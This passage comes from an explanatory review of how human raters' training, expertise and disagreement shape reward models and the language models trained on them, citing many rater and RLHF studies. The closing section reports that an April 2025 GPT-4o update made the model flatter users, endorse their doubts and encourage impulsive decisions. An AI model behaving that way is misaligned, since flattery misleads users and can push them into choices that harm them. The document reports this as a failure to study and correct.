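Training clearly changed the raters' choices, but it is less clear that it changed their judgement. The researchers also asked the trained raters a different question. Those who had learned partial return had to say which path had "the highest score so far", which they could work out by arithmetic. Someone could answer correctly while preferring the other path, and some apparently did. When the researchers asked how often raters agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always),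 the average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. The partial return group had learned to apply a standard they only half accepted, as a company's raters might.

The practice rounds were a poor guide to later work. All ten people in the partial-return group followed the rule equally often in the last six practice pairs, so those pairs could not distinguish between them. In the regret group, how well people followed the rule in practice had no clear relation to how well they followed it afterwards. With ten people, only a strong relation would have shown up, but the result is still a reason for concern about certifying raters on a handful of practice items.

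### When obedient raters teach the wrong lesson

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also learned a reward function from each group's choices and tested how well a van would drive if it followed that function. Data from raters trained towards regret led to near-perfect driving more often than the control group's data did. Raters trained towards partial return followed their rule much more closely than the control group did, but their data led to worse driving.

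The researchers attribute this mainly to the choice of clips. Learning from partial return requires comparisons in which one van finishes early while the other is still on the road, and the random selection contained too few of them. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind, driving improved for every group. Good rater training couldn't make up for the missing comparisons. The researchers overlook this case when they conclude that all the training interventions led to better reward functions.

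Training towards regret also didn't carry over to a new game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth past asteroids and gold nuggets. Raters trained towards partial return applied it there, but those trained towards regret matched their rule no more often than untrained people. The researchers suspect fatigue, because working out regret means looking ahead to the best possible ending, and these raters also had to learn a second game. The regret-trained raters did report more trouble focusing, but their average was 2.4 on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"). They were also less confident that they could work out the score (4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for partial return), so difficulty looks like a better explanation than fatigue. There was also less room to improve, because untrained people already matched the regret rule 73% of the time.

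Raters can check some rules, such as "mark down spelling mistakes", by reading the answer, whatever its subject. Other rules, such as "prefer the answer that will leave the user better off", require raters to predict how each answer will affect the user, and practice on cooking questions may not help much with questions about debt.

Rewording the question had smaller effects, and one was unintended. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge paths by change in expected return. The question did not significantly shift judgements towards that rule, but it did significantly shift them towards regret.

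The experiments were small. About 500 choices in each training group came from just ten people, but the statistical tests treat each pair of clips as a separate observation, so the results are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The researchers also dropped and replaced people who failed a comprehension test or preferred a disastrous clip. In the main training experiment, they dropped 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

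A game with known payoffs is limited evidence about language models. The researchers could teach everyone the value of a coin and calculate which choice followed each rule, but a sentence of condolence has no known value. Most RLHF for language models also treats the whole answer as one step, which largely removes the differences between the three rules. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to matter more for models that carry out long tasks. For example, a rater who sees the first hour of an AI agent's work on software could reward code that already runs or a sound design that will be more useful later, and she would need to know which the developer wants.

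### What raters expect of the model

A rater's choice can also depend on how capable she thinks the system is. For example, a short route beside a cliff is best for an excellent driver but a bad idea for a poor one. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such beliefs change preferences. The researchers randomly assigned people to watch a simulated self-driving car handle traffic well, watch it drift across lanes and crash, or watch neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

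People who had seen the crashes made more cautious choices than people who had seen the good driving. The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes would be 31 percentage points more likely than the other to be the more cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video. The analysis covered 138 of 259 participants and only the choices they were extremely confident about, so the results may not apply to less attentive or less certain raters.

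In computer simulations, Dandekar and colleagues found that preferences usually trained an agent best when the simulated rater understood its abilities correctly. When the agent moved at random half the time, a rater who knew this produced an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for one who assumed perfect play. But when the agent moved at random only a tenth of the time, assuming perfect play worked better (3.1 against 1.5).

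One recommendation is to show raters what the current model does before asking for their preferences. The examples have to be representative, because a company could steer the ratings by hiding its model's failures. For a language model, a calibration session full of invented references would probably make raters suspicious of every citation, and a session without any would probably make them too trusting. Raters in either group might still agree closely with one another. Expectations seem to affect ordinary users too. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) argues that they influence people's evaluations of language models more than performance does.

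### One answer at a time, or two side by side

Developers mostly ask raters to choose between two answers because they expect comparisons to be more consistent than scores. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) repeats this view, citing research from 2018. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested it in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset. After an hour of training, 33 people in a graduate computer science course scored individual answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the same answers in pairs. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

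Agreement was about the same in both formats. Two raters gave the same verdict (one answer, the other, or neither) on 59% of pairs when they compared answers directly, and on 54% when the researchers worked out the verdicts from the raters' scores. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40 for direct comparisons and 0.38 for scores.

But a rater's comparison and scores gave the same verdict only 60% of the time, and only about a quarter of the items that sharply divided raters in one format did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things.

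Some of this could be ordinary inconsistency. The people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* switched which answer they preferred in almost a third of comparisons when they repeated them in the same format. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the studies used different scales and counted ties differently, and Dsouza and Kovatchev did not ask anyone to repeat a task in the same format. Until someone does, a project that calibrates its raters on scores and then collects comparisons should check agreement again in the new format, along with which answers win.

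### The missing experiment

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned raters of language models to training or no training and then tested both their agreement and their judgement. Companies could run such an experiment cheaply, since they already train raters in batches and could delay training for half of the raters.

The test would need right answers that don't come from the training. For accuracy, the researchers could plant factual errors in some of the responses and count how many each group caught. For length or tone, they could ask the people who wrote the prompts which response they found more useful, and see which group of raters predicted this better. The untrained group should get the same amount of practice, but without feedback, because McCusker and Hauenstein found that practice alone improves ratings.

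## Do experts and crowd workers teach models different things?

Companies often treat experts' choices as the right answers for other raters to learn, and they pay well for them. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms that recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train and test AI models, sometimes for $150 an hour or more. Experts notice mistakes that other people miss, but "expert" can mean several things, and not every kind of expertise helps a rater choose the better answer.

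### Expert in what?

An expert rater may be someone who knows the subject. In MultiPref, a public dataset with both expert and crowd judgements, the experts have a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). A pharmacist can spot a wrong dose, but she won't necessarily read patiently or know how cheerful the company wants its model to be.

Other projects look for people who are good at rating, whatever they studied, which means they read both answers, follow the guidelines and make few mistakes. "Expert" can also mean somebody close to the developer, like the OpenAI researchers whose choices set the standard in the summarisation project. *EditScore* (2025), a project on AI image editing, used specialists in generative AI, who are hard to classify because they know how such systems fail but may know little about photography.

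Skill at rating helps with every question, while subject knowledge and closeness to the developer help only with some. Subject knowledge matters most for checkable facts. It also matters for professional standards, such as when to send someone with chest pain to hospital, although members of a profession may disagree about them. On style, the right judge depends on who will read the answer, and closeness to the developer helps only if the question is what the company wants. On contested values, none of the three gives a rater special authority. A doctor knows more than most people about how assisted dying works, but that doesn't entitle her to decide for everyone whether it is right.

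### Two experts and two crowd workers

Miranda and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI built the MultiPref dataset for *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), a paper about which comparisons to send to people and which to an AI rater. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each of the dataset's 10,461 pairs of answers. Miranda and colleagues assumed that raters within a group do not vary and left it to others to check that assumption, which Jha did in *Whose Gold?* (2026).

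The assumption was badly wrong. The two experts gave different verdicts (first answer better, second better or a tie) on 50.1% of pairs. Jha doesn't give this figure for the crowd workers, but the published numbers imply that they agreed with each other on 55% of the pairs where the experts agreed. Their overall rate is probably a little lower, since pairs that are easy for one group tend to be easy for the other. So the experts don't seem to have agreed with each other much more often than the crowd workers did.

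To find out whether the groups chose different answers, Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which neither group was split. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. It is tempting to read the 9.2% as a difference between expert and crowd taste, but groups of two will sometimes clash by luck. Suppose all four raters come from the same population, and each has an 80% chance of picking the more popular answer. Then

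chance that neither group is split = (0.8² + 0.2²)² = 0.46

chance that the groups are united behind opposite answers = 2 × 0.8² × 0.2² = 0.05

Opposite winners would then occur in 11% of the unsplit cases, which is more than Jha found. A fairer test would be to shuffle the four raters between the two groups many times and check whether the real grouping produces opposite winners more often than the shuffled ones.

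Another result does suggest that the groups differ. Jha had three AI raters judge a sample of the pairs, and all three agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. If the groups were interchangeable, an AI rater should agree with both equally often. Jha guesses, but did not test, that the AI raters had learned from crowd workers' preferences. The experts' verdicts may also have been less predictable. Either way, the gap is small compared with the AI raters' own unreliability, since swapping the order of the two answers reversed their verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs.

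Jha also measured the effect of closeness to the developer, using MT-Bench, a public test of chatbots. The test's authors and the experts they had recruited judged some of the same pairs. The two groups gave different verdicts on 30.5% of the 246 pairs where neither group was split, and named opposite winners on 8.5%. These figures are close to those for experts and crowd workers, and the same doubt about luck applies.

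Switching groups did not change the ranking of the six tested models in either dataset. This is weak evidence that rankings are stable, because with only six models there are few pairs that could swap places. Jha estimates that the same switch would change a ranking of ten models 86% of the time.

Jha trained no model on either group's choices, so the comparison can't show whether experts and crowd workers would produce different models. The closest evidence from MultiPref concerns raters' skill rather than their degrees. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a version of DPO that estimates each rater's reliability during training and gives reliable raters more weight. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, this method raised one model's win rate from 39.3% to 44.4% and another's from 26.4% to 28.8%. Giving raters different weights can therefore change a model noticeably. But a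 method that infers reliability from raters' choices may treat unusual taste as carelessness, as filters that remove dissenters may.

### Facts an expert can catch

The case for experts is strongest when an answer can be wrong. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three chatbots each answer 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. Five doctors and ten lay people rated all 90 answers. The doctors' scores differed clearly between the chatbots, with ChatGPT-5 ahead on accuracy, completeness and advice about urgency. The lay people rated all three about equally well.

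The two groups, however, answered different questions. The doctors rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated how practical, clear and trustworthy the answers seemed, so we can't tell how well the lay people would have judged accuracy. The researchers also capped Claude's answers at 300 tokens, a little over 200 words, which may have lowered its scores for completeness.

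The ChatGPT answers that doctors rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. A model trained only on the doctors' ratings might give better medical advice that fewer patients could follow.

Experts also miss errors they don't look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts tested a system that answers questions about scientific papers. All of them compared its answers with the papers, but only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. Anthropic's crowd workers had similarly failed to click on links that didn't work. Telling raters in the guidelines to open every source would probably help both groups.

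Training on more accurate factual labels can improve a model. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports an experiment that trained one copy of a small model on a medical benchmark's original labels and another on labels that the researchers had recomputed. Measured against physicians' labels on 50 items, the model's score rose from 28% to 38.4% with the original labels and to 51.9% with the recomputed ones. The experiment tested the effect of correcting errors and didn't compare experts with crowd workers, so it supports paying for careful checking more than paying for credentials.

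### Standards that professionals don't share

Many medical judgements are less clear-cut than a wrong dose. HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in 2025, includes physicians' decisions on whether a chatbot's answer meets a written criterion, such as telling the user to seek emergency care. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. In nearly all cases, two physicians judged the same answer by the same criterion, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time. Because 77% of all decisions were "met", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Their kappa is therefore about 0.36, lower than the 0.45 for InstructGPT's contractors, although the tasks are very different.

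Hiring better physicians would probably not reduce disagreement much. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in decisions, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, compared with about 13% of cases where nothing was missing, even if the medical question had no settled answer. They could apparently agree that a question was open, but made different assumptions about a missing age or symptom. Still, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so much of the remaining variation could be either random slips or real differences of opinion.

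Psychiatrists provide a more extreme example. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists 90 minutes of calibration, then had them score 360 chatbot answers on eight qualities. The chatbots were answering messages the researchers had written to represent a range of mental health problems. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Answers about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed.

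The psychiatrists agreed least on whether the chatbot had been clear about its limits. One scored 92% of the answers 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI deserved a high score. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to offer therapy. Adding a sentence to the guidelines could settle this point, but it would mean overruling one of the psychiatrists.

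Low agreement on scores exaggerates the problem for preference data, since a constant difference in strictness disappears when each psychiatrist compares two answers. Jafari and colleagues argue that the three psychiatrists also had coherent but different clinical outlooks, and the interviews support this better than the scores do. The paper treats the strictest psychiatrist's high scores on the harm scales as a sign of concern about harm, but elsewhere it describes 5 as the best score on every scale. If high scores are good, this psychiatrist saw the least harm.

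Experts in other fields can be just as inconsistent. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts who compared pairs of research reports agreed with each other only 58% of the time. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts from language research and the IT industry who had scored business proposals. When the experts scored some proposals again three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. The paper doesn't report how many scores this covers, but there may have been very few, because all the reported percentages are multiples of one eighth.

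Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate copy of a small language model on each expert's scores. The copies predicted the exact score between 22% and 46% of the time, depending on the expert. So even among experts in the same role, some can be much harder for a model to learn from than others. But the study had no lay raters, so it can't show whether experts differ from other people. It is unclear which judgements are hardest to learn. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model learns judgements about a proposal's content more easily than those that need outside knowledge or values, but market size, which surely requires outside knowledge, was among the easiest qualities to predict.

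Clear instructions can help experts too. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), raters paid $250 an hour to judge answers in their own subjects found it hard to agree on which answers were correct or better. They agreed more after the researchers told them to focus on major errors and omissions.

### Whose taste in writing?

Experts and lay people disagree most visibly about style. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes, compete with AI models to imitate 50 well-known authors. The writers and 131 lay people compared the results without knowing which ones people had written. When the models worked only from a prompt, the writers preferred the human text 82.7% of the time, while the lay people preferred the AI text.

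A model trained on the lay judges' choices would keep writing much as it already did, while one trained on the writers' choices would learn to write differently. When explaining their choices, lay judges mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while the writers discussed voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives.

After the researchers fine-tuned the models on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI text 62% of the time, so they weren't simply hostile to AI writing. But they shared a training and a profession, and they were judging imitations of critically acclaimed authors. Their taste is a sensible target for a literary writing tool and a doubtful one for a model that mostly drafts emails, whose readers may be right to want text that is easy to follow.

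Developers can also lose sight of expert preferences when they pool votes from experts and general readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), three readers with creative writing training and 19 to 21 general readers judged each pair of texts. If every reader had one vote, the general readers would decide almost every result. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) suggests that differences in taste between readers help explain why studies of AI fiction reach opposite conclusions.

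### Do users know what helps them?

A parent who asks about a child's fever knows whether the answer told her clearly what to do. A doctor can judge whether the advice was right, but not whether a frightened parent could use it. This is a good reason to let users judge tone, clarity and relevance, but a weaker reason to let them judge effects that they can't see or that appear only later.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, looked for such an effect in emotional support. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister forgot her birthday on purpose. The answer can comfort her, suggest another explanation, or agree that the sister meant to hurt her. Two clinically trained raters and groups of about three lay people marked these behaviours in the same 60 chatbot answers.

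| Behaviour | Agreement between the two experts | Agreement between lay raters | Share of cases found by both experts that the lay majority also found | Agreement of AI raters with the experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting the user | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% | 0.67–0.72 |
| Suggesting another view | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% | 0.65–0.71 |
| Endorsing the user's view | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% | 0.63–0.65 |

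(Apart from the percentages, 1 means perfect agreement, and the lay figures use a slightly different statistic.)

Here the two experts agreed with each other far more than the lay raters did, but both experts came from the same university's counselling programme, so they may have learned to look for the same things. The 60% is also less damning than it looks, because it covers only 30 cases, and a case counted only if both experts had marked it, so neither expert could miss one.

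Chi and colleagues found that a chatbot told to act as a friend endorsed users' views more than one told to act as a therapist, and that lay people rated the two about equally helpful. Raters who looked only for helpfulness would therefore do little to discourage endorsement. Endorsement isn't always wrong, since users' views are sometimes accurate. The lay raters judged replies to strangers' posts, so the study doesn't show what people in distress would have noticed or wanted. Chi and colleagues recommend measuring both how helpful an answer feels and what it does.

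Even when the raters are therapists, preference data records which answers they liked, but not whether they would recommend the model to patients. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both users and licensed therapists rated AI answers above those of human therapists. Yet only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend language models to patients for general information, and 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend them for the kind of advice given in therapy. They may know of risks that no single answer reveals, or they may be protecting their profession.

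### From many raters to a few authors

Developers can also ask experts to write down what a good answer must contain, and have an AI rater check each answer against the list. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes training that rewards models directly for meeting expert-written criteria. In a typical version, each criterion has a weight, and

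score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking a mathematical answer is the special case with a single criterion.

Suppose an expert writes three criteria for grading answers to a question about a painkiller: the answer gives the correct maximum dose (weight 5), warns about other medicines (3) and uses plain language (1). An answer with the dose and the warning but a lot of jargon scores 8/9, or 0.89. A plain answer with the dose but no warning scores 6/9, or 0.67. If the expert raises the weight of plain language to 4, the scores become 8/12 (0.67) and 9/12 (0.75), and the plain answer ranks first.

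This author's choice of weight affects every answer the model tries for that question during training, while a rater's choice affects only one pair. There is also no second rater who might choose differently. The author's role is much like that of someone who writes guidelines for human raters, except that the AI rater has less discretion to depart from what the author wrote.

HealthBench spread this power fairly widely. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. *Health-SCORE* (2026) describes a later step that condenses such criteria into a short reusable list for training. In that step, AI helped group criteria that many people had written, but only two experts from the researchers' own laboratory checked the grouping, using a sample of 500 assignments.

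People can audit written criteria in a way they can't audit thousands of unexplained clicks. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) used an AI model and manual checks to compare the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related test, with clinical guidelines. The guidelines directly supported about 89% of the clinical criteria and contradicted 28. The weights assigned to the criteria are harder to defend. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival test, criticizes HealthBench for giving no clear reason why one criterion should count for more than another.

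Experts may also be unable to write down everything they value. When Lin and colleagues added the experts' stated criteria to one of their methods for imitating the experts, accuracy fell for seven of the nine. The method edits a small model's internal weights and may work poorly with extra text, so this is weak evidence against giving criteria to a capable AI rater. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that AI raters were better at telling good answers from bad ones when they had human-written criteria for each question than when they had general criteria or none.

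AI raters vary in how faithfully they apply an expert standard. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1's grades matched physicians' grades about as often as physicians' grades matched one another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o had the official criteria and the correct analysis for a Polish legal exam, but it gave higher marks than the examiners and missed many of the legal weaknesses they found. Those are old models, but newer ones also depart from experts when they judge without detailed criteria. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared how specialists and three models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, ranked medical AI tools. The models' rankings generally matched the specialists' on the best tool but not on the rest. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the specialists' and −1 means the reverse, the models' combined verdicts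 averaged −0.07.

Clearer criteria may not solve this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure that finds the criteria on which AI raters disagree most and clarifies their wording. The AI raters then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. A developer who saw only the increased agreement among AI raters could easily think that they now understood the experts better.

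Experts may soon write fewer of the criteria themselves. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts five lists of criteria and keeps the list that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. Experts' answers are optional. If the strong model writes longer answers, the chosen list could include a criterion that rewards length, even if neither doctors nor patients would have asked for it.

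## How much of the effect reaches the trained model?

Two groups of raters can disagree and still produce much the same model. A change in the ratings affects users only if it changes a reward model's scores and then a language model's answers. The effect can shrink along the way, as it does with isolated rating errors, or grow, as it does with small majorities among raters. Buyl and colleagues could trace raters' priorities into reward models, but not into the language models trained with those reward models.

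Most experiments on rater training measure only the ratings, which are the weakest guide to what a trained model will do. A few also measure the effect on a reward model's scores. Very few train a language model and examine its answers.

### Better-equipped raters and reward scores

At Skywork AI, fewer than 20 trained raters checked preference data for a family of reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave the same raters three similar batches of answer pairs to find out which part of the procedure mattered. For one batch, the raters saw only the conversation and the two answers. For another, they also saw notes from language models that described the task, listed the qualities a good answer should have and gave guidelines for judging that pair. For the third, they followed the full protocol, which added a search engine and AI tools. They had to look up factual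 claims and have a model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves.

| What the raters had | Reward model's average test score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also notes and guidelines | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before the comparison, reward models trained on different batches already scored up to 0.6 points apart. The notes and guidelines added 0.7 points, barely more than that, so their effect is uncertain. Search and AI tools added another 2.1 points, which is much harder to explain by the choice of batch.

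The score is an average over public tests in which a reward model picks the better answer. Many of the tests use mathematics, code or planted factual errors, where raters with a search engine will do better. So the result is good evidence that well-equipped raters make fewer mistakes and that a reward model benefits. It is weak evidence about values, since a reward model could gain three points on these tests and still favour flattery. Liu and colleagues also warn that guidelines for every pair may leave out minority preferences.

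They also mention, without giving figures, that in early trials, reward models trained on a mix of pairs reflecting opposite preferences tended to rely on superficial features such as formatting. If this holds more widely, a project that reverses a guideline halfway through and keeps the old data could teach its model to favor superficial features such as bullet points.

### Different raters, different models

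Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, traced the effect of ratings through to a model's answers. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and gender stereotyping, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts were about gender, and many were hostile. A small "uncensored" chatbot, one without the usual safety filtering, wrote the answers. The researchers had told it to answer in various roles, such as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

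The paper reports that men found these answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that conservatives found them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, as did Black participants by 44% compared with White participants. These percentages refer to odds, so the gaps are smaller than they sound. If 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 35% of men would. If half of White participants found an answer emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would.

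The researchers then used DPO to train separate copies of seven open models on different groups' ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers 5.0 percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.7 percentage points. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 points less toxic than those trained on men's, on a scale from 0 to 100.

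Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 24 points, and choosing women's ratings over men's made about a seventh as much difference. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by only 8.3 points, so the 5-point gap between models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings is large by comparison.

The higher scores may not be improvements, although Ali and colleagues describe them that way. Black participants had been more willing than White participants to call an answer emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Perhaps when people already find an answer considerate, their ratings change the model less during training. But GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores, and its ratings of emotional awareness may simply be closer to those of White liberals. Two human experts checked 50 of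 the responses, with 85% overall agreement, but this check does not show which model Black or conservative participants would have preferred. To find out, the researchers would have to show the trained models' answers to the groups whose ratings they had used.

Careless rating does not explain the gap between White and Black participants' models very well. The paper gives agreement figures only for toxicity, on which Black participants agreed with one another more than White participants did (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 against 0.35). Conservatives agreed less than liberals (0.33 against 0.39), so noise may have contributed to the political gap.

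The samples were also small. According to the extended version of the paper (2025), 138 participants were Black, and each rated five answers, giving about 690 ratings of emotional awareness. All seven models learned from the same ratings, so their agreement shows that training reliably picks up whatever is in the data, but another 138 people might have rated differently. Single training runs also vary for reasons unrelated to raters' preferences. The largest model gained 4.5 points on a general-knowledge test after training on White participants' ratings of emotional awareness, which are very unlikely to have taught it new facts.

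Two features of the study limit what a company can learn from it about rater training. All the raters read the same short definitions, so the study measures the effect of changing who rates, not what raters are taught. The models were also small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and started with few safety behaviors, so their toxicity could fall much further than that of a model that already avoids insults.

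### What happens to disagreement

The same study varied how the ratings were used. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and in 85% of cases they did not all give the same rating. The table shows how much each way of handling the ratings lowered toxicity, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the models learned from | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every toxicity rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
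| The average rating of each answer | −0.229 |
| Every rating, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| Every rating, reduced to agree or disagree | −0.198 |
| The majority rating of each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating of each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating lowered toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and using a five-point scale lowered it about 22% more than using a two-point scale. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information about safety and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

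The table better supports a narrower conclusion, that keeping degrees of opinion seems to have helped, whether or not the dissenting ratings remained visible. Averaging also merges the minority's view into a single number, yet it worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting did little better than taking one person's rating. With three raters and five options, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random.

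The amount of data matters too. Only about 260 of the 1,761 answers can have had unanimous ratings, so the models in the last row had far less to learn from. Projects that discard disputed items risk a similar loss of data. The researchers also created the two-point version by converting five-point ratings and dropping every "neutral" one. Raters given only two options might have chosen differently.

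Training on ratings of one quality can also change another. Models trained only on ratings of emotional awareness became less toxic by about 0.146, more than half the reduction from training on toxicity ratings. Someone who examined only the finished model might wrongly conclude that its raters had been told to penalise insults.

### Changing only the guidelines

No published study seems to have had human raters judge the same answers under two versions of a company's guidelines, then trained a language model on each set of choices. In such a study, any consistent difference between the models would come from the guidelines.

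*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did something close to it with an AI rater. Llama-3.1-70B judged answers to the same prompts under different instructions. The researchers built the same number of preference pairs from each set of judgements and used DPO to train a smaller model on each set of pairs. They averaged each model's results on tests of chat, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Instructions to the AI rater | Trained model's average score |
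|---|---|
| (Before preference training) | 34.03 |
| Score one answer at a time, no guidelines | 43.45 |
| Compare two answers, no guidelines | 41.47 |
| Compare two, explain the verdict | 41.75 |
| Compare two, general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Compare two, general guidelines, explain | 41.23 |
| Compare two, detailed guidelines for each task, explain | 40.33 |

General guidelines made almost no difference, and detailed ones lowered the score by 0.9 compared with general ones. He and colleagues suspect that detailed checklists narrowed the AI rater's judgement. Changing the format from two answers to one had a larger effect than any of the guidelines.

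Guidelines can still be worth the effort despite this result. The AI rater already had a firm idea of a good answer, and general advice about quality probably repeated most of it. Guidelines matter most to a model's character when they contradict what a rater would otherwise choose, like OpenAI's rule against "I know what that's like". These tests can also miss differences in character, since a model that consoles users and one that corrects them could both score 41.

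The nearest equivalent with human raters is the driving game of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in which one group of trained raters followed their rule closely and still produced worse driving. This is a reason to test the trained system as well as whether raters follow their rule.

The experiment with language models would not be expensive. Skywork's raters cost between $0.10 and $0.70 a pair, so judging 10,000 pairs under each of two guidelines would cost between $2,000 and $14,000. The researchers would also need to train several models on each version of the data, because otherwise they could mistake random variation between training runs for an effect of the guidelines.

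### Traits nobody asked for

Raters can also pass on preferences that no guideline mentions. Chatbots are known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate", and Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, examined whether human feedback was the cause. They gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 the first halves of nearly 10,000 medical abstracts and had them write the rest. One was the base model, with only its initial training, and the other had also gone through instruction tuning and preference training. "Underscore" rose from about 4 uses per million words in the base model to 125 in the further-trained model, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.

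Next they tested whether people like the overused words. They recruited 400 people from the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and showed them pairs of similar abstracts, one of which contained more of these words. After the researchers removed inattentive and hasty participants, 4,039 choices remained. People picked the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

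This preference is tiny, but training can enlarge it. Under ideal training, with β at 0.1 and even starting odds, a 52.4% majority would become 72%. A rise as steep as that of "underscore" would need a β of roughly 0.03, which is within the usual range. The explanation is therefore possible, but Juzek and Ward did not train a model on these choices, so they cannot show that it is right.

"Nuanced" is an exception in their data. It had the largest increase of any word, but people chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained the word. They may have learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, while the raters who shaped Llama perhaps hadn't. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), an earlier study by the same two researchers, had 201 participants from India and noted that the public knows little about the people who provide human feedback. Without that information,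 researchers have to guess whom to recruit.

Anyone who wants to remove the preference needs to know its cause. If raters skim unfamiliar text and take impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality, giving them more time or adding a line to the guidelines could help. If the words are just more common in the raters' own variety of English, the raters are making no mistake, and the company would have to decide which variety its model should write.

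A much more serious unintended trait appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model began to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update within days. It first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

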